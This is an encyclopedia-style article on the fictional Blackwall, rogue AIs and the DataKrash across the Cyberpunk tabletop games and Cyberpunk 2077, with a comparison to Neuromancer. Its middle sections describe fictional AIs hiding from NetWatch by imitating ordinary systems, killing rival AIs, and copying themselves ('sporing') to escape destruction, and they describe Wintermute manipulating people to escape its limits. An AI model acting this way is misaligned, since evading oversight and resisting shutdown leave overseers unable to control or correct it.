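# The Blackwall and the Rogue AIs of Cyberpunk, from the Tabletop Game to Cyberpunk 2077

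## The Cyberpunk games and their Net

The Blackwall is a barrier in the fictional world of *Cyberpunk*, a series of science-fiction games that the American designer Mike Pondsmith started in 1988. A hacker's last act wrecks the worldwide computer network, the Net, and sets artificial intelligences loose in it. The Blackwall, itself an AI, keeps them away from the part of the Net that people still use. Most people who know the name know it from *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game by the Polish studio CD Projekt Red that had sold more than 40 million copies by July 2026. The AIs and the crash are much older than the video game and come from the books of a tabletop game, whose four editions do not always agree.

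### Four editions and a video game

In a tabletop role-playing game, each player speaks and acts for one character, a gamemaster runs all the others, and dice decide whether risky actions succeed. Pondsmith's company, R. Talsorian Games, published the first *Cyberpunk* in 1988. Its players take the roles of mercenaries, hackers, musicians and crooks in Night City, a fictional city on the Californian coast. The game is set in 2013, so players now call that edition *Cyberpunk 2013*. *Cyberpunk 2020*, set seven years later, followed in 1990. It sold better, and R. Talsorian published dozens of supplements for it.

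The publisher then deliberately upended its own setting. The *Firestorm* adventures (1997) told of a war between corporations that brought down the old world. *Cyberpunk V3.0* (2005) picked up the story in the 2030s, after the war had corrupted all digital records and many physical ones. Players' responses were mixed at best. The next edition turned many of V3.0's events into an "alternate timeline", according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyberpunk*, which dates V3.0 to 2006. That edition kept the war and the crash of the Net.

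The next edition, *Cyberpunk RED*, is set around 2045. According to *Cyberpunk Red Checklist* by Gray (2026), the line's manager, a starter box came out in August 2019 and the full rulebook in November 2020. R. Talsorian initially delayed the rulebook so that its history would fit the video game's. *Cyberpunk 2077* came out on 10 December 2020, and its expansion *Phantom Liberty* in September 2023. CD Projekt Red also worked with the Japanese Studio Trigger on *Cyberpunk: Edgerunners*, an animated Netflix series released in September 2022. A second series is due on 20 October 2026.

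| Work | Came out | Takes place | What it adds to the story of the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyberpunk* | 1988 | 2013 | The setting. Later timelines put the first true AI and the mind-copying program Soulkiller in this year |
| *Cyberpunk 2020* | 1990 | 2020 | Through its supplements, a varied population of AIs living in the Net |
| *Cyberpunk V3.0* | 2005 | 2030s | A Net too corrupted to use |
| *Cyberpunk RED* | 2020 | 2045 | A Net in fragments after the crash, with AIs and copied minds hiding in the old one |
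| *Cyberpunk 2077* | 2020 | 2077 | The Blackwall by name, and a chip that puts a copied mind into a living head |
| *Edgerunners* | 2022 | 2076 | A heroine whom a corporation trained as a child to dive into the ruined Net |
| *Phantom Liberty* | 2023 | 2077 | A government hacker who draws on what lies beyond the Blackwall |

### Corporations, netrunners and NetWatch

The timeline on the Cyberpunk Wiki, the series' official, fan-written encyclopedia, diverges from real history around 1990. In it, the United States collapses in 1996, martial law follows, and companies take over much of what governments can no longer do. In 2004 two of them, EBM and Orbital Air, start fighting over who will buy an airline. A year later Orbital Air's troops storm the compound of EBM's chief executive and force him to surrender, and other firms conclude that war is a workable way to do business.

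Three more corporate wars follow by 2023. The two companies that matter most for the AIs are Arasaka, a Japanese family firm that sells security and keeps a private army, and Militech, an American arms maker. They fight on opposite sides of the fourth war, which ends when a nuclear bomb goes off in the middle of Night City. By 2077 Arasaka effectively runs the city. Corporate rule also led to many of the dangerous AIs, which armies and companies built as weapons for breaking into each other's networks.

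The Net is the internet of the Cyberpunk world. According to PC Gamer's *Major events in the Cyberpunk RPG timeline*, engineers rebuilt it around the Ihara-Grubb Transformation Algorithms, which let users see it as a space laid out like the real world's geography. A netrunner is a hacker who moves through this space by linking a specialised computer, the cyberdeck, directly to their nervous system. Mateusz Tomaszkiewicz, quest director of *Cyberpunk 2077*, told TheGamer that each visitor sees the Net a little differently, depending on their background and the symbols they know.

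The direct link also makes the work dangerous. ICE is the genre's word for security software, and Black ICE is the kind that can injure or kill the intruder through the connection. R. Talsorian Games' *Kitbashing* (2019), an article on the new rules, gives an example. A netrunner named Redeye plugs into an office building's network while her friends look for loot and fight off three security guards. She has three actions a round in the Net. She cracks a password, maps the system, notices a piece of Black ICE called a Hellhound one level below, and spends her last action on a program that makes her faster. In the second round she breaks off to shoot a guard. In the third she goes down a level, loses the roll for who strikes first despite the program, and takes ten points of damage directly to the brain, where armour doesn't help. She destroys the Hellhound with her next two actions. Black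 ICE is therefore a serious risk in *RED*, but it need not be fatal.

The same article explains why Redeye has to be in the building. In *Cyberpunk 2020* a netrunner could work from a sofa at home, and a hack took so long to play out that the other players were left waiting. After the DataKrash, the setting's name for the Net's destruction, only separate local networks remain, and the netrunner has to walk up to one and plug in. The DataKrash therefore had a practical use for the designers, apart from anything it might mean as a story about AI.

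By 2077 people have a wider network again. In *Cyberspace Is One Of Cyberpunk 2077’s Greatest Mysteries* (Wallace, 2020), Paweł Sasko, the video game's lead quest designer, describes three layers of it. Ordinary people use phones and computers, netrunners work at a level above that, and the last layer is cyberspace proper, which a netrunner enters with their body packed in ice so that the brain does not overheat. Sasko called cyberspace "a storytelling tool," and players can visit it only at fixed points in the plot. So most of what a player learns about the AIs comes from scripted scenes and from what characters choose to tell them.

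NetWatch polices the Net to protect people from criminal netrunners and from rogue AIs, which are self-aware programs that no owner controls. Accounts differ on whom it answers to. TechRaptor, reporting on an early demonstration of the game, called it the government's cybercrime taskforce, TheGamer traced it to the United Nations, and Wallace described it as a provider of security to corporations. These could all be true if states and companies share the work. Its chief opponents in *Cyberpunk 2077* are the Voodoo Boys, a gang of netrunners who want to contact the AIs that NetWatch shuts out.

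### V, Johnny Silverhand and the Relic

In *Cyberpunk 2077*, the player controls V, a mercenary in Night City who takes a job stealing a prototype chip, the Relic, from Arasaka. The theft goes wrong, the chip's case breaks, and V has to put the chip into a slot in their own head to save it. The middleman who hired V then shoots V and dumps the body. The Relic brings V back to life, but it holds an engram, a digital copy of a mind, made from Johnny Silverhand, a rock musician who died attacking Arasaka's tower in 2023. V now sees and argues with Johnny, whose mind is slowly replacing V's own. The search for a cure leads V to the Voodoo Boys, and through them to Alt Cunningham, Johnny's former girlfriend, who has become an AI and lives beyond the Blackwall. She offers to separate the two minds if V gets her into Mikoshi, where Arasaka stores its engrams.

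### When the Blackwall got its name

The Blackwall is a late addition to the setting. The earliest datable use of the word is from June 2019, more than thirty years after the first edition, and it comes from the video game. Tom's Hardware's *Cyberpunk 2077 First Look* reported that CD Projekt Red showed journalists about 50 minutes of play behind closed doors at the E3 trade fair and forbade photographs and recordings. In one scene, the leader of the Voodoo Boys tells V that Alt's digital ghost is beyond the Blackwall. TechRaptor's reporter took this to be a region of cyberspace from which nobody returns, which suggests that the word was new even to a journalist covering the game.

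A few weeks later, R. Talsorian's article on netrunning described the ruined Net without mentioning a wall. The article was about rules and had little reason to mention one, so the omission proves little, but it is consistent with the idea having started with the video game. In July 2020 Wallace still wrote of "a blackwall", in lower case, as something readers would need explained.

The earliest official text on the Blackwall that can be identified with any confidence is the "Artificial Intelligence" entry in the in-game database of *Cyberpunk 2077*, from December 2020. The Cyberpunk Wiki reproduces it in its article on AI. The entry credits NetWatch's netrunners with the design and describes the Blackwall as "a powerful artificial intelligence with only one job", keeping the rogue AIs out of what is left of the Net. The *RED* rulebook is a month older, but the wiki cites it for the AIs'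 hiding places and the limits on AI after the war, and cites only the video game for the Blackwall. An earlier mention could still turn up in the rulebook or in the publicity of 2019 and 2020.

Because the Blackwall was a late addition to the setting, old sourcebooks are poor evidence for what it can or cannot stop. Writers in the 1990s introduced the setting's AIs without a wall to contain them.

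### Which source to believe

Nobody has settled all the contradictions. According to the wiki, Pondsmith has said that the official timeline is undecided for the later editions.

The published rulebooks and the video game take precedence over other sources, and newer ones override older ones, so V3.0 counts only where *RED* repeats it. R. Talsorian itself sometimes decides whether a text is canon. Gray's list, for example, marks a 2024 April Fools' crossover with a bartending game as non-canon. *RED* and *Cyberpunk 2077* take place 32 years apart, so it is sensible to follow the rulebook for 2045 and the video game for 2077.

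Official texts can be wrong within the story because they are often written in a character's voice. For example, in the 1993 sourcebook *Rache Bartmoss' Guide to the NET*, Bartmoss, the hacker who later destroys the Net, argues that most regions of the Net had become AIs and that he had talked to them. Spider Murphy, another netrunner, does not believe it. The database entry in *2077* is also slanted, giving the official line that nobody ventures beyond the Blackwall and then adding "believe what you like". Such passages are much better evidence of what people in the setting think than of what is true there.

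Developers' remarks come next. They show what the makers had in mind, but many date from before release, when the game was still changing. Wallace's article, for example, lists a November launch, which CD Projekt Red later moved to December. On the tabletop side, Gray answers fans' questions, and the fan-kept record at CyberNation Uncensored (2026) counts 644 of them in 2026 alone. Because Gray manages *RED*, the answers carry more weight for 2045 than for the video game.

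Journalists' paraphrases need more care than the quotations in the same articles. TheGamer's article describes Bartmoss as imprisoned in cryostasis, but in the *RED* starter box, which takes precedence, he dies in 2022 and his death sets off the crash.

The wiki is the least authoritative of these sources, although it is often the quickest way to find the others. Anyone can edit it, despite its self-described official status. Many of its claims cite a book or a game, and those are as reliable as the work cited. Others have no source, including its account of how NetWatch began. Its front page also dates *RED* to 2019, which is the year the starter box came out. An unsourced claim there is a fan's interpretation unless a book or a game supports it.

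## Artificial intelligences in the tabletop game before the crash

Some rogue AIs in the tabletop game are older than the DataKrash. The Net of the 2020 era already contained minds that nobody had built on purpose and copies of people whose bodies were dead, and the Cyberpunk Wiki describes AIs hiding there from the authorities. In the database of *Cyberpunk 2077*, however, rogue AIs originate in the DataKrash. Military programs mutated in the wreckage of the Net and turned deadly, and "thus, rogue AIs were born". This account makes sense if it refers only to the mutated military programs.

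Many AIs in that period lived openly and had respectable jobs. In *Home of the Brave*, a 1992 supplement about the United States, AIs watch over children who attend school through the Net and assist the Supreme Court, which is down to five Justices. Others seem to have changed status over time, since names that look chosen replaced what look like equipment labels. The wiki's list of notable AIs for 2020, much of which comes from an issue of the magazine *Interface*, includes Intrepid, formerly INTR3PD, and Lonestar, formerly LS-8068JCN-8998. Vigilante began as VIGIL, short for Vital Intelligence Gathering Information Link.

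### How AIs come about

The wiki defines an AI as a machine or program that knows that it exists and that it might die, and that has creativity, desire and emotion. It sorts AIs into five types but cites books for only two of them, the 1993 *Guide to the NET* for Transcendental Sentiences and the *RED* rulebook for Critical Pathway Plateaus. The other three descriptions may well paraphrase an old supplement, but the wiki doesn't name one.

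Dedicated heuristic controllers are the simplest type and barely meet the definition. Programmers build them for a specific task, and they are self-aware only "in a limited fashion". The wiki describes no aims beyond that task.

Symbolic analysis AIs are also built deliberately. Their designers make them imitate human patterns of thought, which suits them to giving advice, so most work as personal secretaries or online assistants. They, too, want more or less what their makers wanted.

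Critical Pathway Plateaus arise by accident. According to the wiki, a mind can start when a network of holographic crystal processors acquires enough neural links to combine its processing and recognise holographic data. General-purpose controllers running on a large mainframe can have the same result. The first case was Mark I, which appeared in 2013 in a military tactical simulator at Microtech, a computer company in Sunnyvale, California. Stephen Law took the credit, although it had happened by luck. Elsewhere, the same wiki article describes Microtech as "developing" the first true AI that year, which is presumably the company's version of events.

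The first AI that consisted only of software appeared in 2018. The wiki doesn't discuss the significance of this date, but it probably matters a good deal, because an AI that depends on a particular crystal network can't leave the building that houses it, while software can move elsewhere.

Critical Pathway Plateaus vary widely in personality and behaviour, so they have no common aim. The press and NetWatch call this type rogue more often than any other, which is understandable because these minds arise by accident. No designer chose their goals, and their owners may not know what those goals are. R.A.B.I.D.S., the programs that later caused the DataKrash, are a form of this type.

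Soulkilled Pseudo Intellects, or ghosts, are former human beings whose minds were copied into a computer by the program Soulkiller, often against their will. They can now exist only in the Net. The best known is Alt Cunningham, who wrote Soulkiller and became its first victim. The wiki lists no special motive for ghosts, who presumably want what they wanted as people, along with a way out. It also lists "the remains of those humans whose brain patterns were extracted" under symbolic analysis, so copied people appear in two of its five types. That looks like an imperfect merger of two older lists, which is a reason not to rely on the exact number of types.

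An AI's origin doesn't determine its temperament. According to the wiki, some AIs are childlike and curious, some are indistinguishable from ordinary people, and others are alien or godlike. The godlike ones treat humans as ignoramuses. Some AIs behave in ways that resemble schizophrenia or megalomania. Hostility to humans is therefore one possibility among several in the 2020 era.

### Bartmoss's claim that the Net was alive

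Transcendental Sentiences are the strangest type, and the case for them rests on Rache Bartmoss's account alone. *Rache Bartmoss' Guide to the NET* is a 152-page, region-by-region tour of the Net, written as his memoirs with comments by Spider Murphy. Goodreads credits the book to Edward Bolme, while the wiki's citation names D. Ackerman. The publisher's description, reproduced on Goodreads, presents the memoirs as posthumous, although Bartmoss lives until 2022 in *RED*.

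Bartmoss believed that whole regions of the Net were themselves minds, unlike ordinary AIs, which run on the Net or help to manage it. These regional minds supposedly emerge from the Ihara-Grubb algorithms in the processors that keep the Net running, and only those algorithms affect them. The wiki names several from the book: Packard in Pacifica, Rusty in the Rustbelt, Akira in Japan, the Duchess in the Soviet Union and Zero in Africa. Bartmoss found no such mind in the region called Orbitsville, and this "scared" him. An empty region would seem safer, so perhaps he suspected that something there was hiding from him.

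It is unknown whether these minds can perceive anything outside themselves. A Transcendental Sentience might be aware only of its own flow of data and have no notion of an external world. It would then mistake a netrunner who entered the region for another subroutine, possibly a faulty one to delete, and could kill the netrunner without hating humans or even knowing they exist.

That possibility is hard to reconcile with Bartmoss's other claim, that he had talked to these minds. If they know nothing but themselves, it's hard to see whom he was talking to. If he did talk to them, at least some can tell a visiting netrunner from a subroutine. Murphy, who rejected the theory, pointed out that most programmers and AI psychoanalysts (a profession in the setting) dismissed the idea that such minds exist. Her doubts deserve weight because she knew both Bartmoss and the Net well, though experts who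 treat individual AIs might not notice a mind the size of a continent.

The publisher promises that Rache Bartmoss "shows you Transcendental Sentient AIs", but this is advertising written in the book's jokey voice. The wiki lists the regional minds among its notable AIs without qualification, whereas the book includes Murphy's objections. It seems best to treat these minds as an open question in the setting. If Bartmoss was right, the programs he later released wrecked minds he believed he had spoken to.

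### How a rogue AI stays alive

A rogue AI has to run on someone's computer. According to the wiki, rogue AIs of the 2020 era first lived in sub-processors and relay stations, the machines that pass traffic around the Net. They were very exposed to discovery there, so they eventually had to move.

A rogue could bargain with another AI for a share of its space. It could also move into a system that had no mind and imitate whatever that system did. A rogue in a traffic computer, for example, would have to keep the lights changing on time to keep up the disguise. Finally, it could invade another AI's system, kill that AI and take its place. AIs therefore had reason to fear each other as well as the police, which counts against seeing them as a united side.

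An AI that expected to die within moments could "spore". It copied its highest functions into a small compressed file, put a simple, mindless search program at the front, and sent many copies out through the Net. When a search program found suitable hardware, its file unpacked itself there. The AI presumably lost whatever else it had been. The original stayed behind to face destruction, and several spores might unpack in different places. The wiki doesn't discuss which of them, if any, would be the same AI.

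The wiki cites no book for any of these tactics, but they are consistent with the better-sourced parts of the setting. A software-only AI could copy itself, and 2018 leaves a few years for such AIs to spread before the crash.

### Running an AI at the table

The rules of *Cyberpunk 2020* make it easy for the gamemaster to create an AI. A data fortress, the game's term for a guarded computer system, gets three points of Intelligence from each of its processors. It counts as an AI if its Intelligence is 12 or more, which takes four processors. Human characters have the same attribute and normally stop at 10. The gamemaster gives the AI skills and a personality and plays it much like any other character.

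The threshold depends on computing power, not on ownership or goals. A company that only wanted a better fortress may therefore end up with an AI, much as Microtech did with its simulator. The gamemaster decides whether the AI obeys the company, which is useful in a game where an AI might be a guard, a client or a villain.

RPGnet's *CP2020:Netrunning* summarises the menu of actions from which a netrunner chooses. One finds every remote-controlled device within 400 metres, and another takes control of a device if a ten-sided die comes up no higher than the control program's strength. To travel further, the netrunner must move between long-distance links, rolling at least the link's security level. Logging off requires an eight or lower, so a netrunner trying to escape an AI this way has a one in five chance of failing on each attempt.

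### NetWatch before the Blackwall

The authorities also watched long-distance links for trouble. The wiki describes Angels that monitored the links and the data sent over them during the 2020s, and investigated anything unusual before a human had to step in. It also mentions AIs called Powers, after the rank of angels whom God empowered to wage war in his name. The Angels are probably programs too, though the wiki doesn't quite state this. A rogue that sent out spores would have had to get them past these watchers.

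According to the wiki, the Angels helped create NetWatch, but the dates make this doubtful. The 1993 *Guide to the NET* already mentions "Netwatch Icemen", and a Chinese-language fan guide, *賽博朋克網警*, dates the organisation's founding treaty to 2013. The fan guide, from a games site, is a weak source for the exact year, but the 1993 reference is enough to show that NetWatch was part of the 2020 setting. Perhaps the Angels started earlier than the wiki's date, or perhaps the wiki's editors combined two separate pieces of history.

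The Chinese guide gives the fullest description of how NetWatch worked. Governments, corporations and other large organisations supplied its money, equipment and staff, which would explain why journalists later disagreed about whom it served. Its netrunners, who had nicknames such as NetCops, Wolves and Weasels, each patrolled a city, region or continent. They mainly aimed to arrest and imprison offenders, but also used Black ICE to kill or maim.

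All of that describes the policing of human criminals, and there is much less evidence about AIs. According to the wiki, some AIs spored when they faced "imminent destruction", which implies that somebody was destroying them, but it doesn't report a particular hunt or trial. On this evidence, NetWatch dealt with rogues one at a time, as it found them. It could not have cleared the Net that way, because patrols would not notice a rogue that imitated an ordinary system.

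### What comes from *Neuromancer*

Much of this resembles William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). In the novel, Wintermute, an AI that belongs to the wealthy Tessier-Ashpool family, secretly hires Case, a washed-up hacker, for a series of break-ins. Wintermute wants to merge with the family's other AI, Neuromancer, and become something greater, but its makers put limits on it. It cannot remove the limits itself or know the password that would release it, so it manipulates people into doing the job. One of the family's founders arranged for Wintermute to have the wish to merge.

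The Turing police keep AIs within legal limits, and their agents arrest Case for conspiring to augment one. Wintermute kills the agents with the machines of the space resort where they are holding Case. Case also gets help from the Dixie Flatline, a recording of his dead teacher, the hacker McCoy Pauley. It has Pauley's skills and manner, but it knows it is a recording, and it asks Case to erase it when the work is done.

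NetWatch resembles the Turing police but has a broader job and spends much of its time on human crime. Wintermute was created deliberately, has owners and schemes against its restrictions, while the rogues of the 2020 Net are mostly in hiding and many of them began by accident. Dixie is a recording that somebody else stores and switches on, whereas the ghosts are active minds that live in the Net. The closest match comes at the end of Neuromancer, when the merged AI tells Case that it is now the whole matrix, Gibson's name for the worldwide network. This is very close to what Bartmoss claimed about the regions of the Net.

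Pondsmith's own account suggests that Gibson was not the original source of his AIs. In R. Talsorian Games' *Standing in the Shadow of Gibson* (2013), he writes that he had read no Gibson when he began the game, and that his main influences were the film *Blade Runner* and Walter Jon Williams's novel *Hardwired* (1986). Williams, an early playtester, told him to read Gibson, and he went "right out" and bought *Neuromancer*. The account doesn't date this. If it happened during playtesting, Pondsmith could have read the novel before the first edition was finished and may have borrowed from it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that R. Talsorian also published a *Hardwired* supplement by Williams in 1989, which is strong evidence of the game's connection to his novel.

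*Hardwired* also has a character, Reno, whose mind outlives his body in the computer network, so the game's stored dead hackers needn't have been inspired by Dixie.

A debt to Gibson is easier to show in the vocabulary. The Cyberpunk Wiki's *Intrusion Countermeasures Electronics* traces the term ICE to the writer Tom Maddox, who let Gibson use it, and Gibson thanks Maddox as its inventor in the acknowledgements of *Neuromancer*. The game uses the same term and also has black ice that kills. In AltChar's *Cyberpunk 2077 stepped away from Neuromancer Netrunning* (2019), Pondsmith connects the old style of netrunning with Gibson, calling flying around a vast cyberspace a "Gibson-esque worldview" and treating it as a problem for the game's designers. He was describing the resemblance thirty years later, so his remark doesn't settle where the first edition got the idea.

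No comparable statement links the game's AIs to *Neuromancer*. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* calls both early editions "highly evocative" of *Neuromancer* and *Hardwired*, but this is a critic's comparison, and by the time the *Guide to the NET* appeared in 1993, its writers could have encountered scheming AIs and stored minds in many other cyberpunk stories. The similarities between NetWatch and the Turing police, and between the living regions and the merged AI, therefore do not establish borrowing, though the second is close enough that direct borrowing would not be surprising.

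## How the DataKrash set the AIs loose

Rache Bartmoss, who claimed to have talked to the hidden minds of the Net, also destroyed it. The versions of the story share an outline. Bartmoss hated corporations and prepared programs, the R.A.B.I.D.S. (Roving Autonomous Bartmoss Interface Drones), to go out into the Net when he died. They multiplied and left the worldwide network too dangerous to use. Military AIs escaped into its ruins and became the rogues that people in 2077 fear. The versions differ on what Bartmoss wanted the R.A.B.I.D.S. to do, and therefore on how much of the disaster was an accident.

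### Bartmoss and the corporations

Screen Rant's article on Bartmoss gives a full account of his life, though it cites no books for the details. Born in 1992, he started netrunning at four and was soon writing code for companies. He broke their rules, hacked their files to delete the evidence, and moved on to the next job. At a firm called CCI Development he wrote the Daemons, programs that could attack every device on a network at once. They sold so well that he was rich before he was twenty.

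At seventeen Bartmoss met Spider Murphy, who became his apprentice and closest friend. They and two others spent their days hunting and killing NetWatch agents in the Net for fun. Bartmoss despised NetWatch because it protected corporations. Later he moved into an apartment building in Night City's Combat Zone, asked every tenant without neural implants to leave, and arranged for corporate employees to replace them. He then put a program on the newcomers' cyberdecks that controlled what they thought and did, and used them as bodyguards without their knowledge.

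Rache Bartmoss kept his body on life support to stay in the Net. When the Net switched to the Ihara-Grubb algorithms in 2014, he refused to log off, and his heart stopped for ten seconds before the machines restarted it. In 2020 it stopped again and the machines failed. By then he had added a freezer, which preserved his brain. According to Screen Rant, he lived on in the Net as a ghost simply because he was connected when he died. A year later, Militech asked for his help against Arasaka in the Fourth Corporate War. He planned to refuse until Alt Cunningham persuaded him to help. His attack on Arasaka's network went fairly well, but agents eventually traced him, and just before they raided his apartment he set off the events that became the DataKrash.

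### What the R.A.B.I.D.S. were for

An older version comes from the *Firestorm* adventures and *Cyberpunk V3.0*, which GameLuster summarises as one continuous story. R. Talsorian had put the material for a third *Firestorm* book into V3.0. Bartmoss is half-dead in a hidden life-support chamber when a projectile from an orbital platform destroys his apartment. Nobody learns whether he was the target. His death trips a dead man's switch, a mechanism that activates when its owner can no longer stop it.

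The switch released DataKrash, which at this stage was the name of a virus, and the R.A.B.I.D.S. DataKrash scrambled files instead of deleting them. It swapped their headers, sent secret plans to the people they would have hurt, and made countless altered copies, so that nobody could tell which record was true. The R.A.B.I.D.S. were AIs built to hunt and kill, a parting insult to the netrunners and organisations that Bartmoss considered enemies. They learned, rewrote their own code and eventually killed any netrunner they caught, and NetWatch had to shut down the Net.

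Bartmoss was therefore a murderer whose weapons spread beyond their intended targets. *Cyberpunk 2077* gives him a better motive. According to the game's database, as the Cyberpunk Wiki reproduces it, he wanted to steal the data in the corporations' fortresses and release it into the Net. Screen Rant likewise describes the R.A.B.I.D.S. as programs that were supposed to open the fortresses but began corrupting data at once. It is less clear which motive *RED* gives him. When R. Talsorian Games introduced its new netrunning rules in 2019, it called the R.A.B.I.D.S. "nasty, self-replicating attack Programs" and did not mention a plan to free information.

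None of these accounts explains how a program made to steal files ruined a worldwide network. Perhaps little had to go wrong, because a program that breaks into guarded systems and copies itself as it goes is already close to an uncontrolled virus, whatever its author wants done with the files.

The dead man's switch is still part of the story in *RED*, but the projectile can't be part of it in *2077*, because players can find Bartmoss's body on a landfill, still in its freezer. The freezer would hardly have survived a direct hit from orbit. Sportskeeda reproduces an in-game notice that explains how the body got there. A client, whom the notice doesn't name, had rented storage for a large locked freezer for 50 years, with electricity, a high-speed Net connection and the instruction "DO NOT OPEN". The contract ran out in April 2075, nobody answered the calls about renewal, and the company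 threw the contents away. The contract must have begun in 2025, after Bartmoss's death, so someone presumably moved him and looked after him for a while.

### The letter in *Cyberpunk 2077*

In a text that players can read in *Cyberpunk 2077*, a writer named Maria Jimenez presents what she says is an unpublished letter that Bartmoss put out just before he released the R.A.B.I.D.S. He recalls that people hoped the first Net would give a platform to those without a voice, provide unlimited knowledge, and make humanity less divided. Instead, he writes, the Net took away people's privacy, free will and dignity, because corporations had shaped it with "sharp edges, spikes and traps at every corner". He compares it to water that flows into the mind and freezes into ice, which is hard but brittle and will shatter with "one well-placed strike". He tells his readers to watch out that day to see what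 he means.

The letter never mentions stolen files. Bartmoss even writes that the Net itself "cannot be saved", which sounds more like he plans to wreck it than share its contents. But if he also means the corporations' ICE, the strike is a mass break-in, and the letter matches the database. The wording fits both readings, and the pun is surely deliberate.

The letter's timing doesn't fit the dead man's switch well, because a man whose death will trigger the release can't normally announce the day. It fits Screen Rant's version better, in which Bartmoss knows that the raid is coming and starts the sequence himself. The letter may also be a forgery within the story. Jimenez hints that powerful people suppressed it but doesn't explain how she got it.

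Even if the letter is genuine, his complaint about stolen free will is hard to accept from someone who controlled his neighbours' minds for his own protection. He may well have hated corporate control without objecting to control itself. If the aim was to free information, the release failed, because in the older version nobody could trust the information, and in the newer one it lay in a network that almost nobody dared enter. The corporations also lost a great deal, but by 2077 they were back in charge.

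### How the military AIs became rogues

The rogue AIs of *2077* have a separate origin from the R.A.B.I.D.S. They began as AI weapons that armies and companies were already using against each other's networks. Companies had fought the Third Corporate War, which began in 2016, entirely over the Net, according to the Cyberpunk Wiki's timeline. According to the wiki's article on AI, the R.A.B.I.D.S. freed these military AIs, which then mutated into something much more dangerous.

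The database entry is vaguer than the wiki's summary of it. It doesn't name the R.A.B.I.D.S., and it describes the AIs' mutation as "a direct result" of the war in cyberspace that Bartmoss started, without defining mutation. The AIs may have rewritten themselves, as the R.A.B.I.D.S. do in V3.0, or the R.A.B.I.D.S. may have damaged their code along with everything else. The difference matters to anyone trying to deal with the AIs, because a damaged weapon poses a different problem from one that has learned to improve itself.

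If Bartmoss had released nothing, the military AIs would have stayed with their owners, at least for the time being, and would still have attacked people, but on orders. He chose to write the R.A.B.I.D.S. and release them, and no AI persuaded him to in any version of the story.

Without the military AIs, the R.A.B.I.D.S. could still have ruined the Net, but far fewer dangerous AIs would have come out of it. The older rogues were mostly in hiding, and many were harmless. The military AIs were built to get past security, which made them especially dangerous once security failed. The companies that built these network weapons therefore share the blame, although the database puts Bartmoss at the centre.

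Self-modification mainly explains why the damage lasted. NetWatch knew what the R.A.B.I.D.S. were but couldn't clear them out, and programs that keep changing are harder to recognise and remove. This is an inference from the older version, since the later accounts focus more on copying than on learning.

The wiki labels the R.A.B.I.D.S. "Critical Pathway Plateau", a term for accidental AIs, which is odd for programs that Bartmoss wrote on purpose. The label makes sense if he wrote ordinary programs that later became self-aware, which would favour the newer telling over the one in which he built killer AIs from the start. But one line in a fan-written list is thin support, even with the *RED* rulebook behind it.

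### When it happened

Sources date these events anywhere from 2020 to 2023, partly because Bartmoss dies more than once. The *RED* starter box is the best guide, and it puts both his death and the crash in 2022. It starts the war in 2021, as GameSpot found when it went through the box in 2019, though the war became official only in 2022.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Bartmoss's heart stops, and the freezer preserves his brain | Screen Rant |
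| 2021 | The Fourth Corporate War begins | *RED* starter box, according to GameSpot |
| 2022 | A corporate raid kills Bartmoss, and his switch releases the DataKrash virus two weeks later | Cyberpunk Wiki; the starter box supports the year |
| 2022 | The virus infests 78.2% of the Net | Cyberpunk Wiki |
| 2023 | Bartmoss "shuts down" the Net, in the same year as the bomb in Night City | Cyberpunk Wiki |
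| 2035–2049 | NetWatch fails to clear out the R.A.B.I.D.S. and closes the major nodes into the old Net | Cyberpunk Wiki |

The years 2022 and 2023 are compatible if 2022 is the year of the release and 2023 is the year the rest of the Net stopped working. R. Talsorian's remark that Bartmoss acted "towards the end" of the war is loose enough for both. The older version supports the same order. In GameLuster's summary, Arasaka responds to the scrambled records by building a secure database under its tower, and the raid on that database sets off the bomb, so the crash has to come before August 2023. The year 2020 is only when Bartmoss's heart stopped. It seems safest to say that the DataKrash began in 2022.

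NetWatch's part is much less settled. In V3.0, it shuts down the Net, which is already gone by the 2030s. Gray (2019), in *The Maximum Mike Minute, 3/1/2019*, described a test session of *RED* that Pondsmith ran, set about a decade after the war. In it, NetWatch had tried to repair the Net, given up and shut most of the nodes. Gray warned that details might change before publication, and the wiki gives a later date, which suggests that this one may have changed. Wallace, describing the video game, wrote that corporations cut off the public instead. Both could have happened, with companies disconnecting their customers while NetWatch closed the long-distance links.

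If the wiki's dates are right, the old Net stayed physically connected for at least twelve years after the crash. Ordinary people had left, but the R.A.B.I.D.S. and the military AIs could still move through a worldwide network while the effort to contain them failed.

### Separate networks in 2045

In the meantime, people had no worldwide network. According to the compendium in *Cyberpunk 2077*, quoted by Sportskeeda, the stock exchange plummeted and international trade ground to a halt after the DataKrash. Trade also suffered because, in Gray's account, blockades, minefields and sunken fleets had nearly destroyed global shipping. Gray adds that people carried whatever model of phone they could get. GameSpot attributes the loss of the Net to the destruction of the infrastructure that had let netrunners travel the world.

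New networks grew up city by city. Corporate parks had limited private networks in the late 2020s. In 2030 a new company, Ziggurat, set up Night City's first CitiNet, a network for a single city, along with a Data Pool. GameSpot describes a Data Pool as the internet "if it was localized to a city". Residents use public terminals or an Agent, a device like a smartphone, to send messages, shop, look things up and watch independent programmes. Networks inside buildings rarely connect to it.

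The networks in those buildings hold the valuable files. The Cyberpunk Wiki's article on NET Architectures, which cites the *RED* rulebook, describes each as a physical server with software arranged in floors, like a building. The floors hold files and the controls for real devices, with passwords and Black ICE in between. The system is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. When a netrunner unplugs, the defences reset and the next attempt starts from the top floor.

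Disconnecting a server protects it from rogue AIs because their spores can only spread to machines they can reach. The server's owner doesn't need to recognise a rogue AI or write software that can stop it, neither of which NetWatch has managed to do.

As Gray tells it, the owners concluded from the war that being on the Net made them vulnerable, so they would have had reason to unplug even if the AIs had caused no trouble. Once unplugged, a company couldn't link its offices across continents as it had before. It also had to guard its doors as carefully as its passwords, since an intruder now had to "stud the wire straight into a local port". An air gap does little to protect against what a visitor brings in. A netrunner who gets to the lowest floor can leave a custom virus there, which, unlike everything else the netrunner has done, stays after they unplug.

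Governments or corporations (the wiki doesn't specify which) also restricted "true" AI after the war because of the destruction AIs had caused in it. The restriction seems to apply to self-aware minds and not to software that merely acts like a person. Every Agent, the pocket device people carry in 2045, still contains a Self-Adaptive AI, and GameSpot notes that an owner can reprogram one to act as a surrogate lover. It is unclear how anyone checks which kind of AI they have, and the wiki's account of AIs created by accident suggests that a ban on building them would not be enough.

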